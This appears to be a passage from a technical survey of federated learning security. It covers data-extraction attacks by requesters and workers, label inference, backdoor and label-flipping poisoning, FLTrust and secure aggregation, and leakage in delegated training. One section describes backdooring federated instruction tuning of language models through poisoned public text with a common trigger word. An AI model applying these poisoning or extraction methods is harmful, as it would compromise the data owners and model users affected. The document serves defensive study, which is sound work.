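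A worker can also look for weights that ordinary training wouldn't produce. Dabholkar and colleagues scored each part of a small network from 0 to 1 by how varied its weights were. Normally trained parts scored above 0.99 and hand-set parts scored below 0.5. ARES gives all the neurons in one layer identical weights, so this check would probably flag it, though Gong and colleagues didn't test any defence that inspects the model. MAUI, which learns its weights through training, passed the check.

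Wang and Li propose a short trial before each round. The worker trains the new model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the average, spread and largest value in the layers that attackers usually alter. For each measure, it calculates a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the current value and its recent average. A very large score marks the model as suspicious, and the worker can skip the round. The trial took under a second on a computer with a powerful graphics card.

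Z-scores reached $9.75 \times 10^{10}$ under an attack that isolates one image by altering the final layer, while scores for an honest ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000 throughout training. This gap comes from only one attack. Wang and Li don't report how often the trial misses attacks or raises false alarms, so a hospital couldn't use these results to estimate its risk.

They go further and argue that such attacks are not a serious threat in practice. Their main example is SEER, which trains the altered model together with a secret decoder and can recover one image from a batch of 512. They argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation, a technique that links the examples in a batch and that many newer networks no longer use. They also argue that several local training steps would overwrite the altered weights. The argument about SEER is reasonable, but the general conclusion looks too strong.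 MAUI, which came out three months later, worked on a Vision Transformer without relying on batch normalisation, and ARES recovered data after several local steps, though only from small batches.

Carletti and colleagues criticise the trial for monitoring a fixed list of layers. They instead check for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the loss and gradients. These checks require no change to the training protocol, but the worker has to keep a copy of the last model it trained. They report that the checks detect four newer attacks, including SEER and Scale-MIA. ARES and MAUI were not among the four.

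A worker should at least test each new model on its own data before training. Setting the weights to extract data usually spoils the model's predictions, so a classifier whose accuracy suddenly falls from 90% to chance may have been altered. This test is less useful in the first round, when an unaltered model may also be no more accurate than chance.

### Recovering data from fellow workers

Even when the requester is honest, a worker can try to recover other workers' training data, because every worker receives the new model too. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies one dishonest worker among ten. The worker subtracts one round's shared model from the next and divides by the learning rate to estimate the average gradient. Then it searches for images that would produce that gradient.

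The worker can also send manipulated updates to slow training, since a poorly trained model tends to reveal more about its training data. After ten rounds, a backdoor attack reduced the reconstruction error by 4–11% on handwritten digits and 1–5% on pictures of clothes, compared with only observing the training. Reversing the direction of its updates usually helped the worker more, but it also cut the shared model's accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%, which an attentive requester would notice.

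The reconstructed images were poor. The typical error on digits was about 0.29 in the first round, and a uniform grey picture would score about 0.31 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The sample reconstructions show some recognisable shapes, but they are much less accurate than the copies that ARES makes.

Encryption and secure aggregation don't prevent this attack, because the worker needs only the shared model, which it legitimately receives. Other defences can help the attacker. Robust aggregation may discard honest updates, so the average combines fewer workers' data. Noise added for differential privacy slows training, and in the first 20 rounds more noise sometimes improved the reconstructions. Yue and colleagues found that a badly chosen defence could improve the recovered images by 10–15%.

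Small groups are probably more exposed. In the tissue-scan example, a dishonest hospital could subtract its own contribution from the average to get the combined update of just two others.

### What a modifiable model costs the worker

If the requester can see the model but not modify it, a hospital trains the model alone and hands over the finished weights. The requester can still try membership inference on them, but it never chooses the weights the hospital starts from when computing an update. If the requester can also modify the model, it can choose those starting weights in every round. The hospital then has to inspect every model it receives, using checks that researchers have tested against only some of the known attacks.

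Visible structure also prevents attacks through fellow workers, because they no longer receive a new average each round, but it requires giving up federated averaging.

Hospitals that want to keep using federated averaging could ask for proof that each new model is the true average of the last round's updates. This would stop the requester from substituting other weights partway through training. The requester could still choose the starting weights, which may be enough for MAUI to work.

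## Keeping training data with the workers: leakage, poisoning and a defence in one experiment

If workers keep their training data private, the requester can examine only their updates. It can study an update to learn about the data that produced it, or to look for signs of poisoning. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) examined both uses in *Federated Art Chase*, on one small system they built for a summer school in Paris in October 2026.

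### A sketch recogniser with ten workers

The model sorts small black-and-white drawings into ten classes, including circle, donut, star and T-shirt. The drawings come from Quick, Draw!, a public collection gathered through an online game. The requester takes a network trained on photographs and trains it further on 40,000 of its own sketches, which brings test accuracy to 97.50%. It then freezes everything except the classification head and sends the model to ten workers. The head has 12,810 weights and biases, about 1.3% of the network.

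Each worker holds between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, unevenly spread across classes. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the workers sketches that were hard for the model, so that training could still improve it. In each of 50 rounds, every worker trains the head on its own sketches and returns it, and the requester averages the results. The workers see the whole model. The requester sees each worker's new head and number of sketches, but not the sketches themselves, and it does not share its test images.

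The federated rounds barely improved the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the workers' training sketches rose from 90.34% to 91.49%, but the model classified only three more of the 1,365 held-back sketches correctly. On the requester's 5,000 test images, accuracy fell from 97.66% to 97.64%. About 80% of those test images had also been in the requester's own training set, because the team split the data again with a different random seed. The test accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance on new sketches, though it can still be used to compare runs.

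### Reading labels from an update

If a worker takes one plain training step, its update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate. The requester knows the learning rate, so it can divide by it and recover the gradient exactly. The head has one bias for each class, and the gradient for the bias of class $c$ is

$$g_b^{(c)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{(c)} - \frac{n_c}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ on example $i$, and $n_c$ is the number of examples that really belong to class $c$. In words, it is the average predicted probability of a class minus its true share.

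Suppose a worker has one sketch of a circle, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 for "circle", 0.7 for "donut" and 0.1 for "sun". The three gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the only negative one belongs to the true label. With several sketches, a negative gradient still means that the class is present, but a class with a positive gradient may be present too, because the model may have given it too much probability on other sketches.

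This happened in the experiment, where the worker held one line, one circle, one square, one triangle and one star. The requester picked the five classes with the lowest gradients and got four right. It missed "line" because the triangle was a single diagonal stroke, which the model misclassified as a line. This raised the average probability of "line" to 0.2049, above its true share of 0.2, and gave it a gradient of +0.0049. The requester picked the absent class "sun" instead, because its gradient was lower, at +0.0038.

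To find the fifth label, Perifanis and Pavlidis scored all 252 possible sets of five classes, giving some credit to classes whose weights also had large gradients. They multiplied that credit by 0.01, a rule of thumb, and found the right set. Only multipliers between 0.00079 and 0.0188 give that result. A requester that didn't know the answer could easily have chosen a value outside that range, so four out of five labels is the safer estimate.

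In the hospital example, the model has only two classes. If it gives "cancerous" an average probability of 0.30 and the gradient is −0.10, 40% of the hospital's scans are cancerous. The requester doesn't see the average probability but could estimate it from its own scans.

All of this depends on the worker taking a single plain gradient step. In the 50 rounds of ordinary training, the workers made a full pass over their data with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Dividing those updates by the learning rate doesn't give the gradient, and the study doesn't measure how much they reveal.

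### Recovering the drawings

The requester used gradient matching, the standard method of passive gradient inversion, to recover the drawings themselves. This method starts with trial images, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts their pixels until that gradient matches the real one. Each trial image began as an unrelated public sketch of the recovered class.

The attack matched the gradients almost perfectly, reducing the mismatch from 10.86 to 0.0156, but the drawings it reconstructed were wrong. Their structural similarity to the private sketches averaged 0.130, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to private sketches of other classes was 0.055, so they contained a little information about the right drawing. A blank canvas was closer to the private sketches by pixel error. One sketch labelled "triangle" was really a diagonal stroke, but the attack produced a neat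 triangle for it.

Supplying the true labels didn't help. The head receives only the 1,280 numbers that the frozen layers produce for each picture, and these carry too little detail to reconstruct a drawing unless the requester prepares the network first, as in MAUI. The result is therefore reassuring only if the requester doesn't tamper with the model.

### Adding several workers' updates together

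If several workers each take one plain step, the weighted average of their updates equals one step on all their sketches pooled, so the requester can recover the pooled gradient without seeing any single update. Perifanis and Pavlidis used this gradient to estimate how many sketches of each class the workers held in total. They calculated a typical gradient for each class from 96 public sketches, then looked for the mixture of these gradients that best fitted the pooled one.

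| Workers in the sum | Sketches | Labels counted correctly | Score of an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The even guess divides the total equally among the ten classes. It scores well because the workers' sketches were spread almost evenly over eight of them. No worker had any T-shirts or donuts, so with ten workers the fifth of the guessed labels assigned to those two classes are wrong and the rest are right.

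With five or more workers, the attack did worse than this guess. That is weak evidence that summing protects the workers, because the attack was already poor. Its best mixtures fitted the gradient only slightly better than a mixture with no sketches in it. With ten workers, it correctly reported no T-shirts or donuts but missed all six suns and all eight clouds. The public sketches were typical and the model mostly recognised them, while the private ones were chosen because it did poorly on them. A requester with better-matched examples might do considerably better.

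### Poisoning the sketches

In the second half of the study, the workers are the attackers and FLTrust is the defence. To plant a backdoor, a malicious worker adds a patch of 32 white pixels to the bottom right corner of 20% of its sketches, labels them "donut", and then trains normally. The table shows how often the final model classified a patched sketch as a donut, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

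| Malicious workers | Patched share of all training sketches | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% (97.64%) | 0.5% (97.62%) |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.7% (97.64%) | 0.6% (97.62%) |
| 30% | 6.8% | 21.9% (97.34%) | 1.8% (97.52%) |
| 50% | 10.0% | 31.3% (97.10%) | 4.0% (97.46%) |
| 100% | 20.0% | 54.7% (96.84%) | 50.2% (96.48%) |

Under plain averaging, the backdoor lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a requester with a 95% accuracy threshold would have accepted every one of these models. With half the workers malicious, the attack's success rate rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds, so the attack was still getting stronger when training stopped. Freezing most of the network probably weakened the attack, because the head can use only features that the frozen layers already detect.

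In a second attack, label flipping, malicious workers relabelled all their circles as donuts. With five malicious workers, the model classified 0.6% of circles as donuts, the same as without an attack. With three, the figure was 12.6%, because those three happened to hold 64% of all the circles, while the five held only 21%. The number of attackers can therefore be a misleading measure of the threat when workers have different data. A hospital with most of the slides of a rare tumour could do more damage by mislabelling them than two hospitals that have hardly any.

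### Earlier attacks and defences

These malicious workers followed the training procedure and changed only their data. In an older attack, model replacement, the attacker also enlarges the update it sends. Suppose ten workers have equal influence and an attacker among them wants to raise a weight by 0.4, so it sends a change of 4.0. Late in training the honest changes are close to zero, so the average change raises the weight by about 0.4 and the attacker gets the model it wants.

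The early defences compared the updates with one another. Krum keeps the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. If five workers propose changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 4.0 to a weight, the average is 0.92 but the median is 0.2. Both methods need an honest majority and work best when honest workers have similar data. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Heyi Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes later attacks that keep each malicious update within the normal spread of honest ones, which makes comparison much less useful.

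### How FLTrust scores an update

FLTrust compares each update with one that the requester makes itself. In every round, the requester trains a copy of the current model on its root set, which gives a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Each worker's update $\Delta_k$ then receives a trust score based on the angle between the two:

$$s_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

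An update in the same direction as the trusted one scores 1, and an update at a right angle to it or pointing away from it scores 0. The requester then rescales every update to the length of the trusted one and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\sum_k s_k \tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model after round $t$.

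Suppose the model has two weights and the trusted update is (1, 0). An honest worker sends (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and scores 0.8. One attacker sends (−3, −4), which points away from the trusted update and scores 0. Another sends (6, −8), which has length 10 and scores 0.6, so the requester shrinks it to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8)}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx (0.71,\ 0)$$

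Plain averaging would have given (1.27, −3.80). The second attacker still has 43% of the weight, but it can no longer dominate the result by sending a huge update.

FLTrust treated the attackers in the sketch experiment much like the second attacker. It excluded no one, because all ten workers had a positive score in every round. In the backdoor runs, honest workers' scores averaged about 0.4 and malicious workers' between 0.16 and 0.25. With half the workers malicious, the malicious workers' share of the weight fell from 50.1% to 26.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 31.3% to 4.0%. Because the success rate fell proportionally much further than the weight share, Perifanis and Pavlidis think the rescaling also helped. The success rate was still rising slowly at the end, so the defence may only have slowed the backdoor.

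When all ten workers were malicious, FLTrust hardly helped. It can only divide the weight among the workers it has, and all of them carried the backdoor. Their scores stayed positive because 80% of each worker's sketches were clean.

### The root set

The root set in this experiment had 1,000 sketches, 100 from each class, drawn from the data the requester had used for its own training. Using it added only about 6% to the running time. But the test images came from the same pool, which favours the defence, and the attackers did not try to raise their trust scores. Each setting ran only once.

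A requester may not have such a representative sample. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested FLTrust on customer purchase records with root sets that contained too many examples of one class. As that class's share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy without any attack fell from 73.91% to 60.22%, and the accuracy lost to the paper's attack rose from 8.83 to 17.11 percentage points. Accuracy under attack therefore fell from about 65% to 43%.

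Mouri and colleagues also object that a root set breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should hold no client data. The objection is fair if the workers have to supply the examples, but it doesn't apply when the requester collected its own, as in the sketch experiment.

The hospital group has 1,000 labelled scans, which it planned to use as test data. If it uses them as a root set, they influence training, and the model's score on them is no longer an independent test. It would have to split them or collect more. The root set would also need to include scans from every kind of scanner the workers use, or an honest hospital with unusual equipment might get a low trust score.

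### How well the defence holds up elsewhere

Heyi Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences against 15 attacks, and FLTrust was among the best. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attacks that tamper with updates averaged 92.0% with FLTrust and 62.4% with plain averaging. Against poisoned data, FLTrust reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 18.8%. But when workers had different mixes of classes, they found almost no robust defence against either kind of attack. In that setting, FLTrust still averaged about 80% accuracy against tampered updates, compared with around 66% for the next-best defences.

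Easy tasks also make defences look better than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 40% used simple attacks. It also tested the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. With 20% of workers malicious and ordinary federated averaging, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by more on harder datasets, including up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

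The sketch experiment has some of the same weaknesses. Its images are the same size as MNIST's and nearly as simple, and its attackers didn't adapt to the defence. But its workers did have different mixes of classes, unlike those in about half of the papers in Khan and colleagues' review.

*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) suggests how FLTrust might perform in a harder test. It trained the whole network instead of just the head, with four malicious workers among 100. FLTrust kept backdoor success below 3% on two simple image datasets. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success was 20.6%, far above the 1.8% that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured with 30% of workers malicious. The root set was also smaller, at 100 images, so the harder task may not be the only reason for the difference.

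### Workers who collude

That study is mainly about collusion. In a distributed backdoor attack, several workers each train on one piece of a trigger, and the finished model responds to the whole trigger. Earlier papers reported that splitting the trigger made the attack stronger and harder to detect. But they compared several attackers, each with a piece, against a single attacker with the full trigger, so their results don't show whether the splitting or the extra attackers caused the improvement.

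Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison, in which the same number of attackers all use the full trigger. Going from one attacker to several raised attack success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. When both attacks were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In a partial repeat of the original experiment, one attacker sending four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success of four attackers sending one each. Most of the benefit of collusion therefore seems to come from the number of poisoned updates.

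Models trained on the pieces also responded to their best single piece almost as strongly as to the full trigger. That piece's success rate was a median of 86% of the full trigger's, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. A requester that tests only the full trigger would underestimate how many inputs can set off the backdoor.

Attackers don't have to communicate with each other. In XFED, each malicious worker calculates an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the shared model has moved in recent rounds, so that its update stays within the normal range. With 20% of workers malicious, the purchase-records model lost 17.5 percentage points of accuracy under Multi-Krum and 52.9 under FLAME, but only 8.8 under FLTrust.

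Mouri and colleagues consider collusion unrealistic among hospitals or companies because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. This assumes an outside attacker, but two hospitals could agree to cheat if both wanted a model to fail on a competitor's scanners.

### Honest workers with poisoned data

Something similar to the case in which every worker is malicious can happen even when all the workers are honest. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers workers who fine-tune a language model on text from public sources. An attacker plants poisoned examples in those sources without ever joining the training.

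The experiment used ten workers, two models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of trivia questions. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread across the workers, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time. In one version the trigger was the word "Firstly", so many people would set off the backdoor by accident.

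The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes current defences as fundamentally ineffective against this attack. Krum and another defence, FreqFed, kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the workers had poisoned data, but failed above half. Zhao and colleagues didn't test FLTrust, but there is reason to doubt it would help, since it did little in the sketch experiment once every worker's data contained the backdoor. A worker could prove which data it trained on, but that wouldn't stop the attack, because even an honest worker would have trained on poisoned data. Checking the data before training seems more promising, and only the workers can do that when the data are private.

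### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding a random mask, and the masks cancel out when the requester sums the updates. In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital A had 300 scans and a change of 0.08, and hospital B had 100 scans and a change of 0.20. Each hospital multiplies its change by its number of scans, which gives 24 for A and 20 for B. The two hospitals secretly agree on a random number, say 57. A adds it and sends 81, and B subtracts it and sends −37. The requester adds the two to get 44, then divides by the 400 total scans, which gives the correct average change of 0.11.

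Real protocols use a separate mask for every pair of workers and every weight. Their arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so each masked value looks completely random, and they can remove the masks of workers who drop out.

This protects workers from a curious requester, but it also prevents any requester from inspecting their individual updates. The requester would see the same total of 44 if A had sent 1,000 and B −956. Krum, the median and FLTrust all need the separate updates. In the sketch experiment, the 75% label count applies to a requester that sees only the sum, and the 1.8% backdoor success rate applies to one that sees every update. Perifanis and Pavlidis didn't test secure aggregation, and a requester using its basic form could not also run FLTrust.

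### Checking hidden updates

A simple compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and let the requester inspect each group's total, but one malicious worker can then corrupt the total for its group. Suppose three of the ten workers in the sketch are malicious and the requester splits the ten at random into two groups of five. The chance that one of the groups has no attackers is only one in six. With five pairs, an average of 2.3 pairs would have no attackers, but each total would combine only two workers' updates. The label-counting attack still beat the even guess by 10 percentage points with two workers.

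Another proposal is for each worker to publish a commitment, a value that fixes its update without revealing it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm is within a set limit. This would stop model replacement. The proof has to cover every number in the update, so the work grows with the number of parameters trained. For the sketch recogniser, that is 12,810 if workers train only the head and 970,762 if they train the whole network.

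Limiting the length of updates does much less against attackers who send updates of normal size. The malicious sketch workers never enlarged theirs, and XFED is designed to keep its updates within the normal range. Lian and colleagues tested a defence that shortens long updates and adds a little noise, and the backdoor still worked 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The requester could also run FLTrust itself on hidden updates. Each worker would split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers, which would calculate the trust scores together and reveal only the final average. This takes much more computation and communication than adding masked numbers, because the servers have to multiply values that neither of them can see. It also needs a second operator that will not collude with the first. If workers had to prove their own scores instead, they would normally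 need to see the trusted update, and a dishonest worker could then copy its direction.

Secure hardware could inspect the updates inside a sealed part of a processor, if the workers trust the manufacturer. Checking updates takes less computation than training, so the slowdown should be well below the FedSlice paper's estimate for training on such hardware.

Secure aggregation gives the three hospitals limited protection, because the sum combines only three updates. The group would probably gain more from inspecting each update than the hospitals would lose by revealing it, if the hospitals train only the head and can check that nobody has altered the rest of the network.

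## Passing training data to a more powerful device: two Raspberry Pi studies

Workers can keep their data to themselves only if they have a computer that can do the training. A data owner whose device is too weak, such as a heart-rate sensor, may pass some or all of the training to a stronger machine, called an executor. To study what owners give up by doing this, Alkharsh and colleagues audited 29 published systems and ran two experiments on Raspberry Pis, cheap computers about the size of a bank card.

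### Dividing the work

Under full delegation, the executor does all the learning, although the owner may still have to encrypt the data, send it and check what the executor returns. Under partial delegation, the owner does at least one learning step. Most of the partial systems in the audit use split training, which divides a network's layers between the two machines.

The risk depends on who controls the executor. Someone whose watch passes its training to their own phone takes less risk than someone whose watch passes it to a cloud company's servers, even if both machines do the same work. Permission to delegate computation also doesn't include permission to disclose data. For example, a small hospital may be allowed to train on its scans but not to send them to a cloud service.

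The owner needs to know what the executor can infer about the data and whether it did the agreed work. The tasks left on the device also have to fit its memory, battery and connection.

When assessing privacy, Alkharsh and colleagues count everything the executor sees across all rounds, plus anything it gets from colluding parties. A value that looks harmless in one round may reveal more when combined with later ones. If the executor sees that two private numbers satisfy $2a + b = 7$, it can't work out either of them. If the next round shows that $a + b = 5$, it knows that $a = 2$ and $b = 3$.

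### What the 29 systems guarantee

The audit covers 10 systems with full delegation and 19 with partial delegation, all published since 2020. The table lists some of the properties that Alkharsh and colleagues looked for and how many systems fully support each.

| Property | Systems out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Formal cryptographic protection for data or intermediate values | 7 |
| Formal differential privacy | 4 |
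| Privacy analysis that covers linked or repeated rounds | 3 |
| Assurance that a result belongs to the current task or round | 5 |
| Assurance that the executor did the prescribed work | 3 |
| Checks that affect whether the requester accepts a result | 10 |
| Tests of the complete workflow on a constrained device | 2 |
| Measurements of both the owner's peak memory and its communication | 0 |

These counts depend on what each publication reported, and Alkharsh and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates for the whole field. The entry for FedLess also looks doubtful, because the audit counts it among the three systems with an analysis of repeated rounds, but the audit's appendix lists that evaluation as unreported.

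The main finding is that guarantees for separate parts of the process don't guarantee the whole. OVeriFL, for example, adds noise to updates so that the requester learns less from them, but the private cloud that does the training receives the owner's training examples. FedLesScan discards updates that are too old, but doesn't check how the executor produced the ones it keeps.

If one check confirms a message's round and another proves that the executor calculated the enclosed gradient correctly, a dishonest executor can still reuse an old gradient. It could send its correct gradient from round 7, with the valid proof, in a message marked "round 8", and both checks would pass. To prevent this, the proof itself has to cover the round number and the current model.

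### Encrypted inputs with visible errors

Both experiments used PAMAP2, a public set of recordings from nine people wearing motion sensors and a heart-rate monitor during 12 activities. Three Raspberry Pis acted as data owners, each with the recordings of three people. A desktop workstation was the executor, and an older desktop acted as the requester by combining the updates.

In Study I, a linear model with 12 weights and a bias estimated heart rate from 12 chest-sensor readings, averaged over 2.56 seconds. The model trained for ten rounds. One Pi delegated all its training, while the other two trained locally.

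The delegating Pi used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The requester held the decryption key. The gradients from the encrypted calculation differed from the unencrypted ones by at most $6.22 \times 10^{-9}$.

To calculate a gradient for this model, the executor multiplies each record's inputs by the model's error on that record. In one version of the experiment, the requester decrypted these errors and sent them back to the executor, while the inputs and heart rates stayed encrypted. Alkharsh and colleagues made this version by weakening a fully encrypted one, so it doesn't show that any published system leaks this way.

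For record $n$ in round $t$, the error is

$$e_{n,t} = w_t \cdot x_n + b_t - y_n$$

where $x_n$ holds the 12 private readings, $y_n$ is the private heart rate, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ are the model's weights and bias. In the first round, the weights and bias were all zero, so the model predicted zero for everyone. That leaves

$$e_{n,1} = -y_n$$

If someone's heart rate is 92, the first error is −92, and the executor only has to remove the minus sign. In the experiment, the executor recovered the heart rates with an average error of $5.81 \times 10^{-11}$.

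### Recovering the sensor readings

Once the executor knows the heart rates, each later error gives it an equation for the sensor readings:

$$w_t \cdot x_n = e_{n,t} + y_n - b_t$$

The executor knows everything here except $x_n$. Each record has 12 unknown readings, and each linked round adds one equation. Even ten rounds don't determine all the readings, so it chose the smallest values that fitted the equations.

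Alkharsh and colleagues measured recovery by relative error, where 0 means a perfect match and guessing zero for every reading scores 1. The error was 1.000 with one linked round and 0.0817 with five. With ten it rose to 34.74, because some of the equations were nearly redundant, which greatly amplified tiny numerical errors. Ridge regularisation, a standard correction that discourages extreme values, reduced the ten-round error to 0.061, so the high figure isn't evidence that the owner's data is private.

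The low five-round figure is misleading in a different way, because sensors with large readings dominate the total. The relative error was 0.0161 for the magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields, but 0.9906 for the gyroscope, which measures rotation. If a magnetometer reads 40 and a gyroscope reads 0.5, an attacker who recovers 40 and 0 has a combined relative error of about 1%, despite learning nothing about the rotation. The exact heart rates seem a more serious leak than the sensor readings.

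The executor also had to know which errors belonged to the same record from one round to the next to reconstruct the data. With five rounds and only 75% of the records matched correctly, the relative error rose to 358. When the order changed at random every round, it was 1,828. An attacker could do better than either result by guessing zero. But Alkharsh and colleagues don't report any attempt to restore the order, which an executor might manage if each record's error changes gradually between rounds. Shuffling also doesn't hide the list of heart rates in the first round.

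Starting with nonzero weights is a simple precaution, because the first error then no longer equals minus the heart rate. With nonzero starting weights, the five-round reconstruction error was 0.885. Each visible error still reveals a relationship between the readings and the heart rate, so some information leaks.

Keeping the errors encrypted too is safer. In that version, the requester decrypted only the finished gradient, and an attempt to guess people's activities from the remaining metadata did no better than chance. The requester still sees the owner's gradient, as it does in ordinary federated learning without secure aggregation. It also holds the key, so if an executor colluded with it, the requester could decrypt all the data. The experiments assume no such collusion.

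### What encryption costs the owner

Round time in the table covers the whole system, and the other figures are only for the Pi that delegated its training.

| Arrangement | Processor time | Peak memory | Data sent | Round time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 8.21 ms | 7.56 MiB | 0.009 MiB | 0.40 s |
| Unencrypted delegation | 3.98 ms | 7.60 MiB | 0.021 MiB | 0.44 s |
| Encrypted inputs, visible errors | 40.43 ms | 87.60 MiB | 16.26 MiB | 4.93 s |
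| Encrypted inputs and errors | 27.84 ms | 87.74 MiB | 16.26 MiB | 3.19 s |

Delegating without encryption halved the Pi's processor time. With everything encrypted, the Pi used more than three times as much processor time as it would have needed to train the model on its own. It also needed nearly 12 times as much memory and sent about 1,800 times as much data. Rounds took longer when the executor could see the errors than when everything was encrypted.

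Delegation compares poorly here because a model with 13 parameters takes so little work to train. With a much larger model, delegating the training could save more work than encryption adds, but the encrypted calculations would also grow.

### Split training with local labels

In Study II, a network with about 15,500 parameters used 36 motion features to identify which of the 12 activities a person was doing. The owner kept the first and last layers and the activity labels, and the executor ran the two layers in between. Researchers call this arrangement U-shaped, because the data go out to the executor and come back. Each training step works like this:

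1. The owner runs the first layer and sends its outputs to the executor.
2. The executor runs the middle layers and returns the result.
3. The owner runs the last layer, compares the prediction with the label, and sends back a gradient.
4. The executor uses that gradient to adjust its layers, then returns a gradient that the owner uses to adjust the first layer.

The executor never receives the labels, but the gradients depend on them, as in the sketch experiment, so records of the same activity tend to produce similar gradients. Because the executor has a gradient for each record, it can infer labels more easily than a requester can from the averaged update it receives in ordinary federated learning.

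To test this, Alkharsh and colleagues gave the executor 72 records with known activities and had it train a simple linear classifier on the returned gradients. On 108 other records, the classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across activities) was 91.7%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The trained model reached only 40.5% on new recordings. The executor could do much better than the model because the owner had used the correct label to produce each gradient.

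The attack was already highly accurate after the first round. It was exactly as accurate in a conventional split used for comparison, so keeping the labels on the device gave no measurable protection against it. The attack would be harder for an executor without any labelled examples, though these may be easy to get for common activities.

Moving another layer to the owner reduced the data the owner sent by about a third, because the first message then had 64 numbers per record instead of 128. But the gradients still revealed the activity with 94.4% accuracy, and combining gradients from the first, fifth and tenth rounds raised this to 99.1%.

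The executor could also partly identify who was wearing the sensors. A classifier that used both the gradients and the first layer's outputs identified the person with a balanced accuracy of 52.3%. On activities, it scored 81.5%, lower than the classifier that used only the gradients. Since extra information can't make the data more private, the classifiers didn't extract everything available, and a better attack might reveal more.

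If a small hospital used this kind of split training with a cloud service, the service could probably infer which scans were cancerous, even though the hospital never sent the diagnoses. The service would need some labelled scans of its own, which public datasets might supply.

### Authentication does not prove the work

The executor may also skip some of the work. In one version of Study II, the executor attached an HMAC to each response. An HMAC is a short code calculated from a message and a secret key that both sides hold. Here, the message was the response along with its task, round, batch, model state and sequence number.

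The owner rejected all 24 messages that an outsider had altered, replayed or moved to the wrong context. But it accepted all 180 dishonest responses from the executor, which held the key and attached a valid code to each one. In these responses, the executor had done only part of the calculation, reused old results, reversed the sign of a gradient or substituted something else.

This outcome follows from the design, because an HMAC does not depend on how the sender produced the message. The test still shows why an executor might cheat, because reusing old results cut its computation by a median of 56.4% and the owner had no sign that anything was wrong.

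Authentication added little overhead, raising the owner's processor time from 0.313 to 0.318 seconds and the round time from 1.28 to 1.34 seconds. Splitting the model added more overhead. The owner sent 2.19 MiB with authenticated split training, compared with 0.60 MiB when it trained the whole network locally, and rounds took about 50% longer.

One way to catch a lazy executor is to give several executors the same work and accept the result only if they agree. Alkharsh and colleagues suggest this for training without random steps, provided that at least one executor is honest. It is a simpler version of the replicated training that Jia and colleagues tested, and it has the same drawback that more parties may see the owner's data.

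An executor could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly. In *ZKSL*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) use such proofs for split training. They consider it impractical to prove the training of a deep model as one large calculation. Neither method detects poisoned data.

### What small models leave open

The Pis could train both models themselves, so neither experiment shows that delegation lets a device take part when it otherwise couldn't. In a separate test, Alkharsh and colleagues enlarged the activity network. A version with 2.7 million parameters failed to train with 64 MiB of memory but succeeded with 256 MiB. A version with 10.6 million parameters failed even with 256 MiB.

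They didn't measure protected delegation for these larger models. The encryption in Study I already took about 88 MiB with a tiny model, so a device with 64 MiB couldn't have run it in that form. Split training might fit, but it would expose the gradients.

The studies also used only three owners, one dataset and one local network, and they didn't measure energy use, which matters a lot for a battery-powered sensor. The leaks seem likely to occur in other setups, because they follow from how the errors and gradients are calculated, but the overheads are much harder to generalise.

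### WW-FL: training on data that no single server can read

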